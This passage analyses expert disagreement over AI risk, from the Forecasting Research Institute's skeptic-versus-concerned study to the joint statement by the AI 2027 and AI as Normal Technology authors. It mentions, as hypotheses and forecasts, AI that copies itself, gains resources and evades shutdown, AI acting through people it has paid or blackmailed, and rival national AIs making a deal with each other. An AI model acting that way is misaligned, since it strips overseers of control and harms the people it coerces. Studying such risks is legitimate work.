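Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda) would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. That would not change the median skeptic's estimate at all. One skeptic, called Gus in the study, said that these researchers thought so differently from him that a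 change in their views might not be a reason to change his own.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple conformity. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. Participants did not draw this inference about the other group, which suggests that they had come to understand its reasoning but not to trust it.

The table gives each group's median answers for some of the events. For comparison, the median forecasts without any condition were 0.1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned group at the start of the study.

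| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Median superforecaster gives at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
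| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI kills people in two events, the second larger | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% |

The skeptics would react to demonstrations of harm but ignore a theoretical breakthrough that would remove most of the concerned group's worry. The concerned group chose the experts who would judge whether such a breakthrough had happened, giving the skeptics another reason to discount it.

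Six of the questions would not have moved the median person in either group at all. They included faster economic growth and a law requiring tests of AI systems before release, which people often bring up in arguments about AI. Two others were about instrumental convergence. Both groups considered it important, but an important idea can still make a useless crux if the test is too easy to pass. One question asked whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence, and a concerned participant answered that this would tell him little because it would not be very difficult to demonstrate.

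### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

The most promising shared crux was the first event in the table, in which METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group concludes by the end of 2030 that the best models can work out how to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Some version of this question was the best crux available for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The runner-up was best for only seven.

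To measure convergence, the Institute first needed a measure of disagreement. If two people give probabilities a and b, their disagreement is

D = (a − b) × [log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b))].

D is the difference between the two people's probabilities multiplied by the difference between the logarithms of their odds. It equals the sum of what each person would expect to gain in forecasting score by adopting the other's probability if the other were right. The value of discrimination is D today minus the average D after the crux resolves. Calculating that average requires a single probability for the crux, so the Institute multiplied the two people's odds and took the square root.

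This formula also reproduces the percentages in the study. The middle-ranked pair for the METR question was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant. Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find these abilities and Yael gave 31.5%, for a combined probability of about 22%.

| | Combined probability | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
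| Today | | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| Evaluators find the abilities | 22% | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| They do not | 78% | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The probability-weighted average of the last two values of D is 0.466, about 5% less than 0.493. This is the source of the study's best-known result, that one of its top cruxes should close about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues take 5.35% of the 22.7-percentage-point gap, which gives 1.2 points. A plain weighted average of the gaps in the table gives a slightly smaller figure, about one point, or 4.6%.

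If evaluators found the abilities, Blake and Yael would both become more worried, but Yael's worry would grow much more, widening the gap between them. If evaluators found nothing, the gap would narrow, because Yael would become a little less worried while Blake stayed near zero. The same is true of the two groups. Finding the abilities would raise the median skeptic's estimate tenfold, but only from 0.1% to 1%.

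A better crux is hard to find because of the law of total probability. Yael's two possible future estimates have to average out to her present 22.9%, and Blake's to his 0.20%, so if they agreed on how likely the discovery was, the expected gap afterward would still be 22.7 percentage points. Unless the crux could make Blake the more worried of the two, any expected narrowing in percentage points has to come from their disagreement about how likely the discovery is. Blake thinks it less likely than Yael does, so their combined probability gives more weight than hers to the outcome in which she becomes less worried. This accounts for the full percentage point of expected narrowing.

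Carla and David, in the invented example of double crux, did much better because they disagreed strongly about their crux. Their numbers imply that Carla thought it about 86% likely that reviewers can spot deliberately hidden flaws, and David about 26%. The participants in the Institute's study had no crux that divided them as much. They disagreed strongly about what would happen by 2100, but much less about what anyone would observe by 2030.

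The skeptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already contributes 0.1% to their expected forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly argue that if one question were likely to remove most of a large disagreement between the groups, the disagreement would probably be smaller already.

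Resolving some cruxes would increase disagreement. A concerned participant called Riley put the risk at 30% and would lower that to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates, but raise it to 33.8% if they did not. A skeptic called Claire put the risk at 0.0000001% and would keep that estimate either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so Riley would most likely become more worried and Claire would not. Their disagreement should grow by about 10% once the question is resolved.

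Evidence might close more than 5% of the gap by 2030. The Institute measured each question separately and did not ask how people would respond to several surprises at once. The 5% figure is also an average over outcomes that participants expected. If several things the skeptics considered unlikely happened, their views might change a lot.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups looked much closer when the Institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. At a participant's suggestion, it surveyed everyone on the chance that AI would cause extinction, cut the world's population by half, or make people so miserable that they rated their lives below 4 out of 10 on average. The median answers were:

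| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't have to add up to 100%, because each number is the median of a separate set of answers. The last row implies that the median skeptic saw a 30% chance of disaster within 1,000 years and the median concerned participant 40%.

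The survey extended the period and broadened the definition of disaster at the same time. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics', but for the wider set of disasters by the same date, it was less than five times as high. In relative terms, most of the agreement therefore came from counting less extreme outcomes. But the gap on the wider set by 2100 was still 27 percentage points, and it shrank to 10 only over the full thousand years.

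Both groups expected very capable AI. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045. The skeptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

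The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting this delay of centuries. Self-driving cars could handle most situations long before they could handle rare ones, and the last 5% of mental work might also take much longer to automate. Robots may improve more slowly than software, and an AI without robots would find it hard to control physical resources. People may also decide not to use powerful AI after building it. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that an AI could act through people it had paid or blackmailed, and that AI as good as a human researcher would soon build better AI.

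Many of the skeptics thought the risk was too large to ignore. One of them wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, because both are far too high. But someone who expects the danger after 2100 may prefer a different policy from someone who expects it by 2045, since there would be more time to learn from mistakes.

### Different standards of evidence

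These forecasts reflected disagreements about how to reason about the future. According to a concerned participant called Teshi, skeptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned group did the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive.

This choice can greatly change the estimated risk. If extinction requires four failures and each has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total risk is 0.8%. If survival requires four successes and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 41% and the risk is 59%. Neither 30% nor 80% looks extreme, and either list could seem reasonable on its own. Both lists cannot be right about the same world, but the participants had no agreed way to decide which one to start from.

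Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that humans, a species several hundred thousand years old, would disappear within a lifetime. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent, given how many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents.

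The participants found it hard to agree even on what rapid economic growth would mean for AI risk. The Institute asked how likely it was that world growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this 43% and the median skeptic 2%, and every concerned participant's forecast was higher than every skeptic's. Ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less, and four said it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought that people must have learned to control AI if they were getting so much useful work out of it. Each group was split on this, so the event could not have served as a crux, even though the two groups' forecasts were far apart.

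Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Readers of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One suggested that the difference followed from the positions themselves. Nobody has ever built AI that outthinks people at everything, or a technology that could kill every human, so a skeptic can point to the historical record. Anyone who expects a break with that record has to explain why it will happen, and the explanation will have several steps. On this account, the same people might swap styles of argument if the subject were one where history favored the other side.

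Another reader accepted the explanation but thought it did not help the concerned group. This reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, regardless of why people have to make them. Failing to persuade intelligent people whom the Institute chose for their forecasting record was, in this reader's view, a strong sign against such an argument. The reader also thought the concerned group had more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

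The second reader's argument depends on how far a forecasting record carries over to long-range questions about technology. In a six-year online competition that compared superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades. The concerned group also had a precedent, the mammals, so the dispute is partly about which precedent applies. A good record on elections and wars is limited evidence that someone can judge that well. The first reader's suggestion could be tested by checking whether the same people also trust long arguments in debates unrelated to AI, which Rosenberg and colleagues name as a subject for future research.

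### Doubts about the result

The study was small, and its selection of participants made convergence less likely. Every skeptic had already taken part in the tournament and still given a forecast below 1%, so the Institute had chosen people whom one long attempt at persuasion had failed to convince. A foundation that funds work on AI risk recommended most of the concerned participants. Because both groups came from the extremes, the study can show that some serious people do not converge, but not how most AI researchers would respond to the same eight weeks.

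The skeptics also put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group, partly because they had extra reading and question sessions. The case for concern therefore had a much better chance to persuade than the case against it. This makes the skeptics' lack of movement more informative, but the concerned group might have moved further if its members had spent 80 hours on the best skeptical writing. The study also had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how the forecasts would have changed if the participants had only read the news that spring.

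The forecasts about cruxes are the weakest part of the study. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two deadly AI events, their median risk if the events happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, so the events went from raising their estimate of the risk to slightly lowering it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants had also expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered them during the study because of the political response to AI. If people cannot predict what will change their minds, the 5% figure could be too high or too low. With eleven people in each group, most of the ranking of cruxes could also be due to chance, though the top few questions kept their ranks when the Institute tested for this.

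The wording of the questions was another difficulty. When asked about a model that resists shutdown, someone who thinks AI is dangerous will picture an alarming case, while a skeptic will picture a harmless one that only technically meets the definition. They may seem to disagree about what an event would mean when they are imagining different events. A reader on LessWrong, where the Forecasting Research Institute also posted its summary, complained that one of the listed criteria was far harder to meet than the others and would take a human team of engineers. The institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains the code and the individual forecasts under aliases, so others can check the calculations.

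Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects too. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked scholars who had taken part in such collaborations whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, for example that they now knew when each side's intuition holds. Tetlock also worked on the AI study, so this evidence is not fully independent. Scholars in those collaborations at least had new data to respond to, whereas participants in the AI study mostly had each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues note that people with different priors have little reason to converge when they receive little new evidence.

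### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions about AI and the other risks. Overall, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate.

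This makes it harder for either side to argue that its forecasting record justifies trusting its own prior over the other's. A better record would have been the kind of reason Hanson asks for in such cases, but neither group had one on these questions. The result is weaker evidence about who is right about 2100, because the two groups had often made similar short-range forecasts about AI, and similar forecasts earn similar scores whatever happens.

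The groups did differ on the Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022 the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI models reached gold-medal scores in 2025, so both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. Like Christiano's bet against Yudkowsky, though, this is a single result about mathematics. A skeptic could have predicted the 2025 result and still expected AI to take until 2450 to displace humanity.

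Most of the 2023 questions have a 2030 deadline. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answers to show which group understood the near future better, but leave open how much that should count toward forecasts for 2100. The participants could have helped answer this by stating in advance how far they would defer to the other group if its short-range forecasts proved more accurate overall. The study didn't ask them that, though it did ask how they would respond to each event and to experts they trusted changing their minds.

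## A joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In November 2025, six people signed a list of eleven points about AI on which they agreed. Five of them belonged to two teams that had published rival accounts of AI's future that April. The sixth, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini, belonged to neither. The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, by contrast, used aliases and never had to write anything together.

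### Two accounts of AI's future

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. It argues this through a dated story in which AI companies use AI to do AI research, each generation helps build a better one, and the systems soon far surpass people. Governments and armed forces come to rely on them. In the worst ending, the United States and China each count on an AI to protect them from the other, and the two AIs make a deal with each other. In a better ending, a mediocre system for controlling AI gives people enough time to muddle through.

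The story in *AI 2027* is so detailed that it is unlikely to come true in every particular. Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepts this in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026). He says a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine. The story's dates roughly matched the median forecast of its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing.

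Less than two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) published *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, mainly because many steps separate a new ability from its effects on society. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. In the slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan illustrates these stages with language models, an AI code editor, individuals who make simple apps with AI, and extreme personalization.

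Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so faster progress in the laboratory does little to speed up the others. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI helps or harms people mainly when someone deploys it, which gives society many chances to steer it. They argue in the opening of *AI as Normal Technology* that people can keep control of AI as a tool without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They do not forecast what might follow the world they describe, and they point out that someone living at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have planned for electricity.

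### Why the two accounts are hard to compare

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They describe each account as part of a worldview, in which assumptions, vocabulary, predictions and ways of reading evidence support one another. People find the claims of their own worldview almost too obvious to state, even when other people hold a contradictory one.

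Because their worldviews differ, the two teams ask different questions. The *AI 2027* team often asked Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 would look like, and they answered that it would look much like 2025. The *AI 2027* team then asked about 2035 or 2045, and saw the lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a scenario makes sense only within the *AI 2027* worldview. In their own worldview, very different futures remain possible, and people and institutions can choose between them.

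They also object to putting a probability on an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds, but for AI catastrophes there is neither a past record nor a precise model. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, answers that nuclear war has the same problem. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, yet Narayanan and Kapoor do not call that risk speculative. Because one team will not give a number, nobody can measure the gap between the teams as the Institute measured the gap between its two groups.

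The teams also react differently to news about models. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some of them became more sympathetic to the idea of AI as normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was strange. They expect slow change because adoption is slow, even if the models keep improving quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence about whether they are right. In effect, they give most news about models a likelihood ratio close to 1. *AI 2027* depends on abilities continuing to rise, so the same news is evidence for or against its forecast.

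Many people have looked for a middle position, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing parts of two worldviews can produce contradictions. They add that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about nearly everything.

This account explains a good deal, but a team could also use it as an excuse. A team may dismiss good criticism if it expects critics to misunderstand its premises, and may never learn that it was wrong if it expects no news to count against its view. In their reply to Alexander, Narayanan and Kapoor largely avoid this problem by naming a development that would count against theirs.

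### The exchange with Scott Alexander

Alexander answered the essay for the AI Futures Project in the summer of 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor thanked him for a good-faith effort but felt that he mostly talked past them because he had misidentified their cruxes. They declined to answer point by point because they expected to talk past him too.

Alexander's main crux is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. His team expects this loop to begin within 2 to 10 years and to make most of the limits described in "AI as Normal Technology" irrelevant. He was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it. They reply that the obstacles lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a smarter AI would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial. They also doubt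 that the loop is close, because AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglected neural networks for decades.

Alexander replies that these outside obstacles hardly exist inside AI companies, where the loop would start. These companies face little regulation, know how to use AI, and already use their own models. Once they had superintelligence, it could help clear obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. He also doubts that AI must always learn slowly from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how fast developers could expand testing. Alexander responds that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so today's AI may just make poor use of its data. One reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles doubted this comparison, because learners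 seemed to draw on skills they already had, perhaps from evolution, which a machine would not start with.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that recursive self-improvement is not a crux for them. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Seeing that happen would therefore change their minds to some extent, so the two teams may have been closer to sharing a crux than the exchange suggests.

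The argument about human ability went worse. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that much of the error in both tasks comes from chance, and that people already perform near the limit of what is possible.

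Alexander accepts that forecasting ability has a limit but sees no reason to put it at the human level. Superforecasters did better than the pundits of 1980, and teams of superforecasters with good software later did better still, so anyone who had announced a ceiling along the way would have been wrong. He adds that there is no reason to expect evolution on the savanna to have produced the best possible forecasters. This baffled Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued at length that biology does not fix human ability, because people get most of it from their tools, including AI. After several readings, they still could not tell where they and Alexander disagreed.

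Both sides expect people to forecast better as their tools improve. They disagree about whether an AI working alone will forecast much better than a trained team with simple tools. A tournament can measure that, and it is one of the best tests available to them, but the argument about the savanna distracted both sides from it.

The two sides disagreed even about how fast people were adopting AI at the time. Alexander, a doctor, cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. They also noted that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after these became available. In their view,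 diffusion depends on how much people use a product and for what, not just on whether they have access to it.

More data on average use would probably not settle this, because Alexander's argument rests mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. If hospitals take 30 years to change, that need not weaken his argument, just as a disappointing model doesn't weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's. He still called them "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", and noted that many of their policy proposals matched his team's.

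### From conversations to a common text

Narayanan and Kapoor preferred moderated conversations to an exchange of essays, and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. Like Shah, they valued getting immediate replies and talking in private, where people can ask basic questions without embarrassment and then edit the conversation for publication. On one podcast, Kokotajlo conceded to one of the pair that forecasts he made in 2021, though very accurate about the technology, had mostly been wrong about its effects on society.

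In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted a two-day workshop. Kapoor, Carlini and Thomas Larsen, an *AI 2027* author who had done research at MIRI, spent it looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Christiano and Yudkowsky had had the same difficulty finding something to bet on, and the Institute's two groups had also often agreed about the next few years.

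Carlini then wrote a first draft of what the teams agreed on, based on conversations at the workshop and elsewhere. The others rewrote and edited it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published the result as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *Common Ground* doesn't say how long this work took, but it was probably far less than the roughly 1,200 hours that participants spent on the Institute's study. Only three of *AI 2027*'s five authors took part: Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. Alexander, who had argued against the essay in most detail, did not.

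The table lists the eleven points and what the teams still disagree about within each. A benchmark is a standard test for AI, and it is saturated when AI does at least as well as human experts on all of it. The teams define "strong AGI" (strong artificial general intelligence) below the table.

| Point | Type | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Conditional | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
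| 2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | Conditional | How likely that is |
| 3. Most existing benchmarks will likely saturate soon | Prediction | What high scores imply about real work |
| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | Prediction | How long the failures will last |
| 5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Prediction | Whether something far bigger will quickly follow |
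| 6. Alignment is unsolved | Present fact and policy | Whether other forms of control could be enough |
| 7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems | Policy | Whether people might safely allow it one day |
| 8. Transparency, audits and reporting are beneficial | Policy | None stated |
| 9. Governments must be able to follow what the AI industry does | Policy | None stated |
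| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Policy | None stated |
| 11. A secret, rapid rise in AI abilities would be bad | Conditional and policy | Whether self-improvement would produce such a rise |

### How a definition made agreement possible

The first two points depend on what "strong AGI" means. The authors describe it as "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that learn, adapt, handle new situations, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best people. Such systems could do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

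This is a very high bar, and it closely matches the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to move to new tasks as AI takes over old ones, and progress to slow wherever AI still needs human help. Strong AGI would by definition be better than people at the new tasks too, so both reasons for expecting normality would disappear. Below the bar, some work remains that only people can do well, and *AI 2027* can agree that AI is still a tool. A footnote adds that AI may stop being normal somewhat before it reaches the bar, especially if it takes a long time to go from doing most jobs to doing nearly all of them.

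People can agree on what would happen if strong AGI arrived and still expect opposite outcomes, because they disagree about how likely it is to arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people both give radical change in the next decade a 95% chance if strong AGI arrives in that time and a 5% chance if it doesn't. If one thinks strong AGI is 60% likely to arrive and the other 2%, the first should put the chance of radical change at 59% and the second at about 7%.

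In double crux terms, the teams found a shared crux. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or lost its usefulness if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade. This is a much clearer commitment than anything in their exchange with Alexander. But the crux is so close to the original dispute that it will hardly be settled any sooner. The *AI 2027* team thinks strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within the decade. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone will build it in a laboratory by making language models bigger, because building it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace.

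They also leave open whether AI could reach the same level gradually and still count as normal. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even gradual progress to that level would be hard to call normal, because it would at least start a major public debate about whether the AIs were conscious and had rights.

### Where hedges carry the agreement

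Careful wording also made it easier to agree on the predictions. Under the heading that most benchmarks will likely saturate soon, the authors write that it is "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI will saturate all the benchmarks in three technical reports on recent models. As with the 2023 statement on extinction, people with very different estimates can accept this wording. Similarly, the heading that compares AI to the internet uses the word "will", but the authors write below it only that AI "could" be at least as transformative as the internet.

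The fourth point gives the example of booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Neither side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't do this reliably at the end of 2029. *AI 2027* expects developers to fix such failures plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while *AI as Normal Technology* expects it to take much longer. Failure in 2029 would therefore be close to what *AI as Normal Technology* expects, but an unlucky outcome in the view of *AI 2027*.

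All the authors also make some firmer predictions, including that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 and that people will still do most jobs at the start of that year. The *AI 2027* authors agree "only barely". Their median forecasts for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, compared with 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published *AI 2027* in April. Kokotajlo then gave strong AGI at least an even chance of arriving before 2029, so he could not have agreed to the first prediction at the time. Some of the common ground therefore exists because one team's forecasts moved later. The team attributes the change to events and to a better model of timelines, and doesn't mention being persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor.

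### The predictions against the evidence of 2026

The benchmark prediction looks accurate so far. It included even ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026, when the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a new OpenAI model had reached 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed.

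Both teams expected high scores, so these results don't favor either. They disagree about what the scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think that benchmarks measure the wrong thing, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. One result from 2026 supports part of their criticism. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability that the joint statement also covers, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. However, the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, so in this case a score could also understate a model's ability.

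Under the first point, the authors wrote that before strong AGI, AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". This claim has held up less well. Writing in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and their co-authors examined Google's claim that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They were skeptical because the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and Google did not clearly define human intervention or release the code or logs. But they also wrote that the experiment adds to mounting evidence that agents can do certain kinds of tasks with little or no help "for very long periods of time".

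Nobody had defined "long", so the original sentence was still defensible. But if AI can work for long periods before it reaches strong AGI, it loses one of the features that made it look like an ordinary tool. *AI 2027* expected AI to stop being normal early in that situation.

The joint statement did not cover persuasion or forecasting, but the two teams differ on Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier predictions about both. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people who had strong incentives to persuade. The AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is strong evidence against the idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion, but weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, which was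 about getting people to act against their own interests. A donation costs the donor money, but the donor may be glad to have given it.

The forecasting prediction was still unresolved in the summer of 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes a Metaculus tournament of about fifty questions in which people took the top two places and an AI came third. He says the best AI systems are very slightly better than the best people at finance and very slightly worse at everything else, and he expects them to draw level in about six months. Alexander calls forecasting "a great test case" and says he has found no decisive refutation of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about it. If AI stops improving near the level of the best people, he thinks they may be right about persuasion and research as well. If it keeps improving past that level, he thinks people should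 worry that it will do the same in other skills. He expects a decisive answer within two years.

The test is weakened because neither team has said how large a lead would count as "meaningfully" outperforming people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. He estimates very roughly that if a prediction market stood at 50% for an event that was going to happen, the best possible AI would on average put it between 54% and 62%. He would find that exciting, but Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call a gain of four percentage points small. The two teams would need to agree on a threshold before the results come in, as Carla and David did in the invented example of double crux.

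### The promised indicators

At the end of the joint statement, the authors said they were working together on measures that would show early which of the two futures was coming. A reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The reader suggested a hard case, in which AI does 60% to 70% of the tasks in AI research by 2027 but people still have to supply the new ideas. One team might see this as the start of the loop, and the other as another bottleneck.

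No joint set of indicators seems to have appeared since, and each team has kept measuring what matters most in its own account. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Narayanan and Kapoor have called for "open-world evaluations", in which independent researchers follow an agent through one long, realistic task and describe what it did. They also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform a field of work. But they regard such abilities as necessary and not always sufficient for a large effect on society, so an alarm from their system would be evidence against their theory without refuting it.

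### Whether agreement on policy is enough

A critic could say that the statement recorded agreement that already existed and did nothing to resolve the main dispute. The workshop had already shown that the teams' near-term forecasts overlapped, and Alexander had noticed months before the statement that both teams wanted transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers. None of the authors reported changing their mind about the long term while writing it.

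Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered this objection in their September guide. They consider common ground on policy more important than shared beliefs. They argue that even the easy measures both sides support will be very hard to put into practice, and that if governments can't manage those, there is little hope for the radical measures that people worried about superintelligence want. Other groups have also tried to agree on policies first.

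This answer is convincing for measures that both teams want for their own reasons. In the statement, they call for mandatory disclosure of safety measures, independent audits during and after training, and legal protection for outside researchers. Because both teams make these demands, a legislator can act on them without first deciding which team is right. One reader thanked the teams for making it harder to use disagreement among experts as a reason to abandon caution.

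The answer is weaker where one team's preferred policy looks harmful or useless to the other, as in the sixth point. Both teams say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and build controls that work even if it is. Narayanan and Kapoor think these controls will help manage AI whether or not anyone solves alignment. The *AI 2027* team expects them to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. Alexander had compared relying on them to using good passwords against the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. The teams would therefore probably divide a research budget very differently.

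The two sides' later writing shows a wider gap over restrictions on AI itself. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, which would keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, meaning defenses spread across society. They would accept some modest controls, such as voluntary tests before release, to give defenders time to prepare.

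Alexander, by contrast, wrote in 2026 that his movement was putting its money and energy into a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI. When he asked two AI forecasting systems how likely such a treaty was, he got answers of 1% and 2.2%. He stayed hopeful because he thought the question was probably outside what these systems are good at, but admitted that he was rejecting their forecasts the first time they really conflicted with his worldview. A government that adopted every policy in the joint statement would still have to decide whether to seek that treaty, and the two teams would probably give it opposite advice.

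## Argument maps and numerical models of the dispute

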